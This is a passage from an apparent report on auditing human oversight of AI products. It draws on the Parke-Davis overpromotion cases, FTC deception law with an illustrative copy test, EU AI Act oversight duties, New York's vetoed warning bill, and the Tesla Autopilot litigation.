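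Product-liability law also leaves out many of the harms unchecked AI can cause. US courts have not settled when software, or the text a chatbot writes, counts as a product. Product-liability lawsuits usually require an injury or damage to property. A business that only lost money because of an assistant's wrong sales forecast would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit the developer's liability.

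### What Parke-Davis printed and what its salesmen told doctors

*Overpromotion* is marketing strong enough to cancel the effect of a product's printed warning. Two California cases about the antibiotic chloramphenicol show how courts reason about overpromotion. The drug company Parke-Davis began selling the antibiotic in 1949 as Chloromycetin. Medical journals soon linked it to aplastic anaemia, a rare and often fatal condition in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. In 1952, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated and let the company keep selling the drug with a warning.

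The California Court of Appeal's 1964 decision in *Love v. Wolf* describes the warnings the company then gave. The label said that blood disorders might be associated with "intermittent or prolonged use" and that adequate blood studies were essential. The circular that came with the drug also told doctors not to use it indiscriminately or for minor infections. The company sent letters about the danger to 200,000 doctors and put a shortened warning in its advertising. By one estimate in the case, Parke-Davis had publicised warnings to the medical profession 85 to 90 million times.

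Parke-Davis also had 600 or 700 sales representatives, known as detail men, who visited doctors in person. Its president told them that there was "no valid scientific proof" that the drug caused aplastic anaemia, and the company instructed them to tell doctors this. The representatives also learned that the FDA had cleared the drug "with no restrictions on the number or the range of diseases". The court thought these statements might be literally true but did not amount to a fair warning. Parke-Davis boasted in one advertisement of more than 11 million patients treated, and it described side effects in its advertising as infrequent and generally mild.

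In 1961, the drug brought in $68 million of Parke-Davis's $190 million in gross sales, or 36%. From this, the court inferred that doctors couldn't have been limiting it to typhoid, typhus and the few other infections for which the plaintiff's experts considered it suitable. There was also evidence that Parke-Davis knew many doctors were prescribing it for less serious conditions and had not told its salesmen to discourage them.

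Carney Love's doctor, John Wolf, prescribed Chloromycetin in 1958 for a sore gum and then for bronchitis. She received 96 capsules over several refills and had no blood tests. The following spring, another doctor diagnosed aplastic anaemia. Wolf knew about the danger from the labels, from Parke-Davis's letters and from his own studies. But he testified that the company's salesmen had begun recommending the drug again in 1958, with brochures suggesting that it was "not as bad as it had appeared in 1952". He said this had partly influenced him, along with knowing that his colleagues were using it.

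The court held that if overpromotion induced a doctor to disregard a warning, the warning was "withdrawn or cancelled". The claim also required evidence from which a jury could find that the doctor had prescribed the drug for an infection for which the company had recommended it. There was evidence for both points, so the judges refused to dismiss the claim against Parke-Davis. They nevertheless overturned the $334,046 verdict and ordered a new trial because Love's lawyer had behaved outrageously throughout the first. A second jury also found Parke-Davis liable, and the company lost its appeal in 1967.

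### The doctor who said the marketing had not influenced him

The evidence of influence was weaker in the California Supreme Court's *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co* (1973). Phyllis Stevens had lung surgery in September 1964, and her doctor, A. J. Beland, prescribed Chloromycetin six times over the next eleven weeks. She developed aplastic anaemia and died of pneumonia on 25 December 1965.

By then, the written warning was stronger. The package insert stated that fatal blood disorders had occurred even after short treatment and that doctors should use the drug only for serious infections. But the package went to the pharmacist, and Beland testified that he had no access to the insert. Parke-Davis gave doctors calendars and rulers that carried the drug's name without a warning, and its full-page "reminder" adverts in medical journals didn't mention side effects. The FDA allowed this omission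 as long as the adverts gave no specific advice on use or dosage. Earlier editions of a drug encyclopedia widely used by doctors had included a warning in the entry for Chloromycetin, but the 1962 edition did not.

Beland said he had learned of the dangers from journals and colleagues, and he could not recall any particular information he had received directly from Parke-Davis. The company argued that he had therefore made his own decision, which broke the link between its marketing and the death. The court rejected this for two reasons. First, jurors could disbelieve him, since drug salesmen had visited him and he had read journals that carried the adverts, and another physician testified that the promotion had "played a role" in inducing doctors to prescribe the drug unwisely. Second, even if Beland knew the danger, a careless prescription was a foreseeable result of the campaign, and indeed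 the "desired result".

The judges also noted that the salesmen could have delivered the warning during their visits without extra burden. *Sterling Drug v Yarrow*, a federal case about another drug, included a similar dispute over whether salesmen were the most effective way to warn doctors, and the manufacturer lost its appeal in 1969. For an AI product, the nearest equivalent to a salesman's visit may be when a user connects an email account or approves a purchase, because the developer already has the user's attention then.

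### Using the overpromotion cases in an audit

The two decisions supply a list of facts that an auditor can look for:

| Fact in the chloramphenicol cases | Equivalent for an AI product | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parke-Davis warned doctors against using the drug for minor infections | The developer tells users what to check and when | Dated terms, manuals and help pages |
| Salesmen and adverts played down the danger | Slogans, demonstrations or defaults suggest that checking is unnecessary | Saved adverts, sales material and screens |
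| Salesmen left out a warning they could easily have given | The approval screen omits the instruction to check | Inspection of the interface |
| The company knew that doctors used the drug too widely | Logs show that users approve actions they haven't read | The developer's internal records |
| The promotion influenced the doctor | The design or advert influenced the user | Testimony, account history and experiments |
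| The patient developed the condition described in the warning | The required check would have caught the error | An incident report or a planted error |

Outsiders can usually examine what the developer wrote, how it promoted the product and what appears on the screen. They will rarely learn what the developer knew unless it publishes its data, as Anthropic did, or a court orders it to hand over its records. The Parke-Davis case is also a reason not to score a product by the number of its disclaimers. The company had repeated its warning 85 million times, and the court still wanted a jury to consider what doctors had heard from the salesmen.

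Causation limits how far an auditor can take this comparison. The California Court of Appeal said that if overpromotion had not caused the overprescription, Parke-Davis would not be liable, however careless its marketing had been. A misleading advert for a coding agent is therefore irrelevant to a claim by a programmer who never saw it and would have skipped the review anyway. The *Stevens* jury was allowed to infer from fairly thin evidence that the marketing had an influence, but scientists would want a comparison group before drawing the same conclusion. The appeal judges decided only that a reasonable jury could find that the warning had been cancelled, which is a lower standard than proof that it was.

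The doctor's role is also unusual. A drug company must warn doctors, but if it does so adequately, it doesn't have to ensure that the warning reaches the patient. A hospital or police department that buys AI software might play a similar role to the doctor's, because it has its own experts and can train its staff. Most people who use a chatbot at home have nobody in that role. An earlier California court had cleared the manufacturer in a case where the doctor received an adequate warning and knowingly took a calculated risk. A developer would have a much better defence if an expert user understood the risk and nothing in the product or its marketing had encouraged them to ignore it.

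But the user's carelessness did not automatically excuse the company in either case. The *Stevens* jury held both Beland and Parke-Davis liable. Google's Antigravity terms put the responsibility on the user, but an injured third party never agreed to them. A court could find that both the user and the developer contributed to the harm.

### The FTC's net-impression test

Consumer-protection law doesn't require an injury. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, marketing is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC judges the net impression of the whole presentation. A federal appeals court described this in 1963 as looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

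Under this test, fine print does not correct a misleading main message, because "reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline", according to the FTC's policy statement. For example, Kraft's adverts for Kraft Singles emphasised that each slice of cheese contained five ounces of milk. Processing removes some of the calcium, so a slice has only about 70% as much as the milk. Kraft added this figure in small print to some of the adverts, but the FTC still found the adverts misleading about calcium, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1992.

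Cyberspace.com and its partners posted cheques for about $3.50 to small businesses and individuals. They disclosed in small print on the back that anyone who cashed the cheque was agreeing to pay for internet access. About 225,000 recipients were billed, but fewer than 1% ever logged on. In a case against the company, decided on appeal in 2006, the court accepted this as evidence that most had not realised they were buying anything. An auditor could use an AI product's logs in the same way. If a developer claims that customers understand they must check each source, but almost nobody opens one, the claim becomes harder to believe. This wouldn't disprove the claim, because people can understand a duty and still neglect it.

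When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message, so it would judge an advert for doctors by what doctors know. A promise of faster police reports could mislead a member of the public but not an experienced police chief who knows that officers have to review drafts.

The net impression test is a poor fit for some oversight gaps. A default that skips approval is not necessarily deceptive if the developer explains it clearly when the user signs up. The test would be more useful against a product that customers reasonably believed needed no supervision, when the developer required it in terms that few of them read. If someone showed that an advert for Copilot was misleading, Microsoft's entertainment clause would do little to correct it, because the clause is in a separate document.

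### A copy test, step by step

The FTC can judge an advert's message without a survey when the message is plain enough, as the appeals court allowed in the Kraft case. When the message is less obvious, lawyers often use a *copy test*, in which researchers show people the advert and ask what they understood from it. The following example uses invented figures.

An auditor wants to know whether the sign-up page of an AI accounting tool leads people to think that they needn't check its work. The page has the slogan "Your books, done", with "Review all entries before filing" in small type at the bottom. The auditor recruits 900 owners of small businesses who might buy such a tool, and randomly assigns 300 to each of three versions:

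1. The real page.
2. The same page with the slogan replaced by "Accounting software for small businesses".
3. The real page without the small print.

Participants view the page for as long as they like, then answer an open question, such as "What does this page tell you about the product?" Next, they choose from several statements about whether the owner has to check the entries. The options include "the page doesn't say" and "don't know". The open question comes first so that the answer options can't influence the response to it.

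| Version | Believed that no checking was needed |
|---|---|
| Real page | 126 of 300 (42%) |
| Neutral slogan | 51 of 300 (17%) |
| No small print | 132 of 300 (44%) |

The control group is essential because some people will guess their answer or already believe that accounting software needs no checking. Subtracting the control group's 17% from 42% leaves 25 percentage points that the auditor can attribute to the slogan (95% confidence interval about 18 to 32). Removing the small print raises the figure by only two points, which could easily be chance, so the small print did little to correct the slogan.

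No fixed percentage makes an advert deceptive. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, a federal appeals court was reluctant to overturn a finding of deception if the advert had misled 10% or 15% of buyers. Twenty-five points would be strong evidence by comparison, but the company's lawyers would still attack the choice of participants, the wording of the questions and the neutral slogan. They might also argue that the survey page looked different from the real one on a phone.

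A copy test measures what people believe but not what they do. Some of the 126 owners might check their books anyway, and some who noticed the small print might not check. The auditor could have the same people use the tool on accounts with planted errors and compare what share of the errors they catch. An audit of oversight needs this second test, though a lawsuit over deception might not.

### What the EU will require from 2027

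The EU AI Act differs in that its main oversight duties apply before anything goes wrong. They cover only *high-risk* systems, such as certain AI used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. A general coding assistant or a chatbot for personal use usually falls outside this group.

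For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act divides the work between *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and *deployers*, the organisations that use it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must also separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police, migration and border control. This two-person rule is one of the few oversight duties in the Act that an auditor could test by counting.

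Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier find this duty oddly narrow. It falls on the provider, although the bias appears in the deployer's workplace, and awareness may not be enough if the design itself encourages overreliance. They also expect the rule to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Planted errors would solve part of that problem, since the tester knows the right answer, but they would be difficult to use for decisions on which experts disagree, such as whether a student's essay deserves a higher grade.

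Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that describe the human oversight measures. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that public bodies and certain other deployers must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe how they will carry out oversight in line with the instructions. A deployer that switched off a review step required in the instructions could therefore be in breach even if the provider had designed the system well.

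None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in the summer, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Many older systems may be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

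The amendments also softened a training duty that already applied to AI systems in general. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### Whether the interface must match the instructions

No provision expressly requires the interface of a high-risk system to encourage the checks described in its instructions, but several provisions together come fairly close. Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct, so a provider can't describe an approval screen that doesn't exist. If the screen exists but rushes people past the evidence, a regulator could argue that it prevents the effective oversight Article 14 requires. The regulator would have to prove that oversight was ineffective, because a mismatch between the instructions and the interface would not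 be enough.

Providers also have some freedom to leave oversight to their customers. They can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A provider might tell a hospital to have a second doctor review certain results, but not build a screen for that review. This could work well if the hospital has enough doctors, but an auditor who inspected only the software would miss the arrangement.

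Under the Act, oversight has to reduce the risks that arise when people use a system for its *intended purpose*, which depends on the provider's "promotional or sales materials and statements" as well as its instructions. A provider that advertised a recruitment tool for choosing whom to reject would find it hard to defend oversight designed only for sorting applications. Oversight must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from ordinary human behaviour. Skipping a tedious check is easily foreseeable, but regulators and courts have yet to decide whether it counts as misuse in this sense.

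### New York's vetoed accuracy notice

Legislators can also require a warning directly. In March 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill on generative AI. As Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) explains, the bill would have required companies to "clearly and conspicuously" display a notice that the system's outputs may be inaccurate. The fine would have been $1,000 for each user who didn't receive the notice.

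Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November. According to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, she objected that it covered artistic content that isn't meant to be factual and might violate constitutional protections for free speech. Clyde Vanel, one of the sponsors, hopes to negotiate a compromise next year. The bill would have made little difference to ChatGPT, which already displays an accuracy warning, but it would have affected Grok, which according to Campbell has one only in its terms.

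The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked for the veto in August. CCIA (2026) argued that showing a warning too often causes "alert fatigue", and compared such warnings to cookie notices and to the medical equipment alarms that nurses learn to ignore. It feared that voice assistants might have to read out a warning before every answer, because of a requirement to "consistently apprise" users. Legislators had removed that requirement before they passed the bill, but the summary on the New York State Senate's page for *Senate Bill S934A* (2025) still contained those words, which may explain the mistake.

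The objection is still reasonable without the deleted wording. A permanent line of text doesn't interrupt users, so it should annoy them less than an alarm, but the research on habituation suggests they can stop noticing it just as easily. A legal duty to display it could also give developers an excuse to do nothing more. But they would be unwise to treat the notice as complete protection. In *Stevens*, the California Supreme Court held that following the FDA's directions on warnings might not be enough if a company knew of greater dangers.

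CCIA also overstated the law when it claimed that courts allow compulsory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible". The US Supreme Court has allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial advertising under a less demanding test, and a federal district court upheld a New York law that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. That ruling was under appeal in March. It is less certain that the same reasoning would support requiring a notice on every image generator.

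Other laws require narrower disclosures or regulate the product's behaviour. In the EU, developers have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system since 2 August 2026, but this duty doesn't include warning them that its answers may be wrong. Three weeks before the veto, Hochul signed a law that prohibits a list of "unsafe" features when companion chatbots interact with children, and a company can't satisfy it just by adding a disclaimer. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general can sue developers who break the law.

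Under a California rule in force since 2025, health facilities and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so in a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. They can leave the disclaimer out if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This gives clinics a reason to arrange reviews, but the exemption doesn't depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the faulty drafts.

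## Court and regulator findings on Tesla's driver assistance

Regulators and judges have probably examined Tesla's driver assistance more thoroughly than any other product that depends on human supervision. They have compared Tesla's instructions with its product names, advertising and software. In one lawsuit, the court also had data from the car and sworn testimony from its driver.

Most of these cases concern Autopilot, which combined lane-keeping (Autosteer) with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. It is a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, so the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car. Full Self-Driving, a more expensive package, does more of the driving but also requires supervision.

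### What Tesla wrote and what the car allowed

Much of the evidence on the 2019 Model S appears in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims against Tesla a jury should hear. The table also includes wording from a later case in California.

| Touchpoint | Date | What drivers or buyers encountered | Effect on supervision |
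|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | 2019 car | Autosteer is for use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver" | Supports |
| Message at each use | 2019 car | Keep your hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over | Supports |
| Product names | From 2014 and 2016 | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Discourages |
| Advert | 2016 | "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" | Discourages |
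| Chief executive | April 2019 | Elon Musk predicts that human intervention will soon "decrease safety" | Discourages |
| Website | From May 2021 | Trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" | Discourages |
| Choice of road | 2019 car | Drivers can turn on Autosteer on roads that the manual rules out | Discourages |
| Attention check | 2019 car | The car detects hands on the wheel, not where the driver is looking | Mixed |

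The manual is a good example of a testable requirement because Tesla specified both the roads and the driver's condition. The clearest mismatch is that Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways, but the car let them use it on a two-lane county road. The software could already tell these roads apart to some extent, since it limited cruise control to 45 mph off the highway, but Tesla did not use that information to block Autosteer there.

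Musk's statements are harder to score. In the April 2019 remarks that Bloom quoted, he was mostly predicting. He expected human intervention to make driving less safe by the following year at the latest, and thought Autopilot would have to detect hands on the wheel for at least another six months. Bloom summarised his remarks as a claim that Autopilot was too advanced to need driver monitoring. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the court rebuked the plaintiffs for taking statements out of context. An auditor should therefore save the whole passage and record predictions separately from claims about the current product. A prediction can still make drivers less watchful, particularly if it is about the car they own.

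### Federal findings on driver attention

Two US agencies examined whether drivers were paying attention. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations but can't order a carmaker to follow them. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it recommended that Tesla and five other companies restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether the driver was engaged. Tesla didn't respond to the report. It maintains that the other agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later rejected the recommendations.

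The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida records that NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, reached a similar view of Autopilot. The agency concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use", while the system's ease of use and degree of control over the car encouraged drivers to trust it. In the crashes NHTSA studied, drivers had often braked or steered late, or not at all. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much, and noted that other carmakers generally used more cautious words such as "assist".

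These findings come from crashes, so they can't show how often Autopilot drivers look away on ordinary trips. They are better evidence that the warnings failed to keep some drivers engaged, as NHTSA concluded.

Tesla responded with a recall in December 2023 that changed the software's checks on drivers but did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA then opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes in recalled cars. In May 2024, the agency also told Tesla by email that its social-media posts conflicted with the company's message that drivers must stay in control, because the posts could encourage people to treat Full Self-Driving as a chauffeur. The email gave the opinion of agency staff and was not a formal ruling, but it shows that a regulator can identify this kind of conflict without waiting for a crash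 or a lawsuit.

Federal investigators don't always blame Tesla's driver assistance for a crash. The NTSB found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. The Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

### California's ruling on the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, focused on Tesla's advertising. In November 2023 it filed accusations alleging that Tesla had marketed its cars as if they could drive themselves or might later be able to. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the case relied on two product names and on the website's promise of trips that required no action by the driver.

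Tesla's lawyers pointed to numerous disclosures that drivers must actively supervise the features, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). They also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, and that the case violated its right to free speech. The DMV's silence doesn't change what the names led buyers to believe, though the complaint about delay is understandable, since a company may build a brand around a name that its regulator has left alone for years.

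After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla. In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, the judge wrote that reasonable consumers would probably believe, wrongly, that a car sold under the name Full Self-Driving Capability was safe without a person's "constant, undivided attention". Tesla's disclosures therefore did not stop the names from being misleading, much as fine print often fails to correct a misleading claim under the net-impression test. The judge also thought the ambiguity was deliberate. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that Tesla's names follow a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

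The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to resolve its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had by then renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

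Tesla had already filed a lawsuit, dated 13 February, to overturn the finding, according to Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026), which also reports that the company had discontinued Autopilot altogether in the United States and Canada. Tesla argues that the DMV failed to prove that consumers were misled into thinking the cars needed no supervision, according to EVMagz. This is a fair objection to citing the ruling as evidence of how many drivers Tesla misled, because a judgement about what a reasonable consumer would probably believe does not provide that number.

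Better evidence on how many buyers saw the wording comes from a lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving claims, part of which a federal judge allowed to proceed as a class action in August 2025. The judge considered buyers of Tesla's costly driving packages "highly likely to visit the website" because Tesla sells directly to customers, without independent dealers (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). The Autopilot page was typically the only written source of detailed marketing information from Tesla. An auditor could use similar reasoning for an AI product that customers can buy only through one sign-up page.

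### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla*, the case that produced the fullest record, began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in his Model S with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator to go faster than the cruise control's 45 mph limit. The car continued to steer, but it displayed a message that it would not brake while he was pressing the pedal.

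McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. At about 62 mph, the car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously hurt. The Tesla's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes.

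If a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot imposed a "strikeout" and switched itself off. The car's records also showed that McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and carried on using Autopilot. By the time he crashed, he had already had one strikeout on that trip and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded this pattern but did not offer him training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

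These records are stronger evidence than the manual's list of warnings because they show that the car detected repeated inattention and that the consequence for McGee was little more than a brief stop. The attention check also had a basic flaw, which it shared with the rule that an officer must change 10% of a Draft One report. It measured something a person can do without reviewing anything. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* (2025) reports that Tesla for years inferred attention from force on the steering wheel, and that some owners fooled the system by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. In the last 20 seconds before the crash, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel while he was looking for his phone.

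### What the driver knew

McGee's testimony complicates the claim that Tesla's marketing misled him. He understood that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he was responsible for detecting stop signs. There is no evidence that he saw the 2016 advert, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. His ideas about Autopilot came partly from information about the car and probably from online videos, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

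McGee knew that he was supposed to supervise Autopilot, but he also believed that it would help protect him from a collision if he didn't. He testified that if there was a parked car in the way, "it would stop and not hit it".

Research on whether users understand a product can easily miss this kind of belief. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Judging by his testimony, McGee would have been among the other 93%. An auditor should therefore ask users both whether they have to check and what they expect to happen if they don't. For an AI agent, the auditor might ask whether users expect it to stop before deleting the wrong files.

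The plaintiffs had little other evidence that the name "Autopilot" caused confusion. Their expert, Mary Cummings, blamed the crash on McGee's complacency and confusion about Autopilot, but conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users.

### The verdict and the appeal

In June 2025, Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim, the one most directly concerned with Tesla's statements, so the verdict is not a finding that Tesla's advertising deceived McGee. She let the jury consider whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that the warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. The jury heard some of Musk's statements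 because they could help it decide what an ordinary consumer would have expected from the car.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its one-third share:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Angulo's losses | $70 million |
| Losses of Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of these losses | $42.6 million |
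| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | $242.6 million |

More than four-fifths of the $243 million award against Tesla is punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the award, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

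Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and business groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court set the limit at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the total Tesla owes would fall to about $170 million.

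### Tesla's case against the verdict

In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and was not looking at the road. McGee admitted that he would have stopped if he had been paying attention. Tesla tested the top-rated cars of 2019 and said that none could have avoided a crash in those conditions. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that switching off Autopilot would not have prevented McGee from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone in any car.

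Tesla also compared its design with its competitors'. Of the more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to approved roads, and only four used a camera to watch the driver. Tesla said the Cadillac was a poor comparison because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads, whereas Autopilot required hands on the wheel and followed lane markings. Tesla also argued that restricting Autopilot would have denied drivers its safety benefits on other roads, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane might have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there.

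Tesla argued that nobody needs a warning that it is dangerous to drive through a stop sign while looking for a phone. It had nevertheless warned McGee in the manual, when he first turned on Autosteer, and each time he used it. Tesla said that McGee admitted he had never read the manual, and that under Florida law an inadequate warning can't have caused an injury if the person being warned didn't read it. Tesla also said that Musk's statements concerned future technology, that McGee had never heard them, and that Musk had cautioned that Autopilot did not respond to stop signs.

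*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise advocacy group that also supports Tesla, objects to the punitive damages. It says that Florida reserves them for conduct comparable to manslaughter, whereas Tesla met industry standards and kept improving its warnings. In *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025 on facts the foundation considers similar.

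Tesla's argument is strongest on emergency braking. If no car on sale could have stopped, it is hard to see why an ordinary buyer would have expected this one to. The argument is weaker on the strikeouts, because a longer lockout would have taken effect well before the last few seconds. McGee had already received a strikeout on that trip, and if Autopilot had stayed off, he would have had to steer the car himself. He might still have reached for the phone, but he would have had less reason to think the car would drive safely while he did.

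The comparison with competitors matters for legal fault and punishment but less for an oversight audit, because Tesla's design would have conflicted with its own manual even if every carmaker had let drivers use lane-keeping on unsuitable roads. The argument about the unread manual may defeat a claim about the wording of the warning, but it also suggests that the manual was a poor way to get McGee to supervise the car. Developers who treat their terms of use as a formality face a similar difficulty.

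### What litigation records add to an audit

An outside auditor could have read Tesla's manual, watched the advert and tried Autosteer on a country road, but only Tesla and people with access to the car's data could have counted McGee's strikeouts. The lawsuit made public the German survey and McGee's sworn account of what he thought the car would do. Anthropic published usage data for Claude Code, but when developers don't publish such data, court filings may be the only source of this kind of evidence.

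The records also let an auditor check one party's account against another's. Tesla told the court that McGee received one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, he received a visual alert about the cruise control 66 seconds before impact and nothing more until Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. Both accounts can be accurate only if most of the warnings came in the first nine seconds of Tesla's 75. A count of warnings alone would therefore suggest that the car warned him more often in the last minute than it did.

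Each side selects evidence that helps it, so an auditor should read the opposing filings as well as the judge's summary. When deciding whether a claim should go to a jury, a judge must view disputed facts in the light most favourable to the side that wants the trial. Bloom's June 2025 order is therefore good evidence of facts that both parties accepted, but not of the plaintiffs' disputed claims.

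Official proceedings are also slow. The jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and by the time Bloom upheld it, Tesla had discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada. In California, more than four years passed between the website wording of May 2021 and the DMV's decision. AI developers can change a default several times in that period, so an auditor needs to run a new test before applying a finding about an old version to the current one.

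The cases that reach a verdict are also unusual. Lawyers are more likely to sue over a death than over a near miss, and Fortune (2025) notes that Tesla's crash cases are often dismissed or settled before a jury hears them. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. In September 2026, Tesla confidentially settled a case about a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge had allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a fraud claim based on the Autopilot name and Musk's statements. A trial might have tested the effect of the marketing more directly than *Benavides* did.

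Even a full trial may not reveal which design choice mattered. The *Benavides* jury heard arguments that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot worked, monitored drivers better, designed the braking differently and given better warnings. Tesla complained that nobody could tell which of these theories the verdict rested on, and asked for a new trial if any one of them lacked support. For the same reason, an auditor cannot use the verdict to decide how many points to deduct for a weak lockout. The 33% is Tesla's share of responsibility for one crash, not an estimate of how much Autopilot raised the risk of crashing.

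California's ruling concerned the names more directly, but drivers' behavior after it won't show how much the names affected them. Tesla withdrew both the Autopilot name and the system, so either could explain any later change in drivers' attention. To isolate the name's effect, researchers would have to give drivers the same system under different names and measure how often they looked away from the road.

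## Building and testing a score

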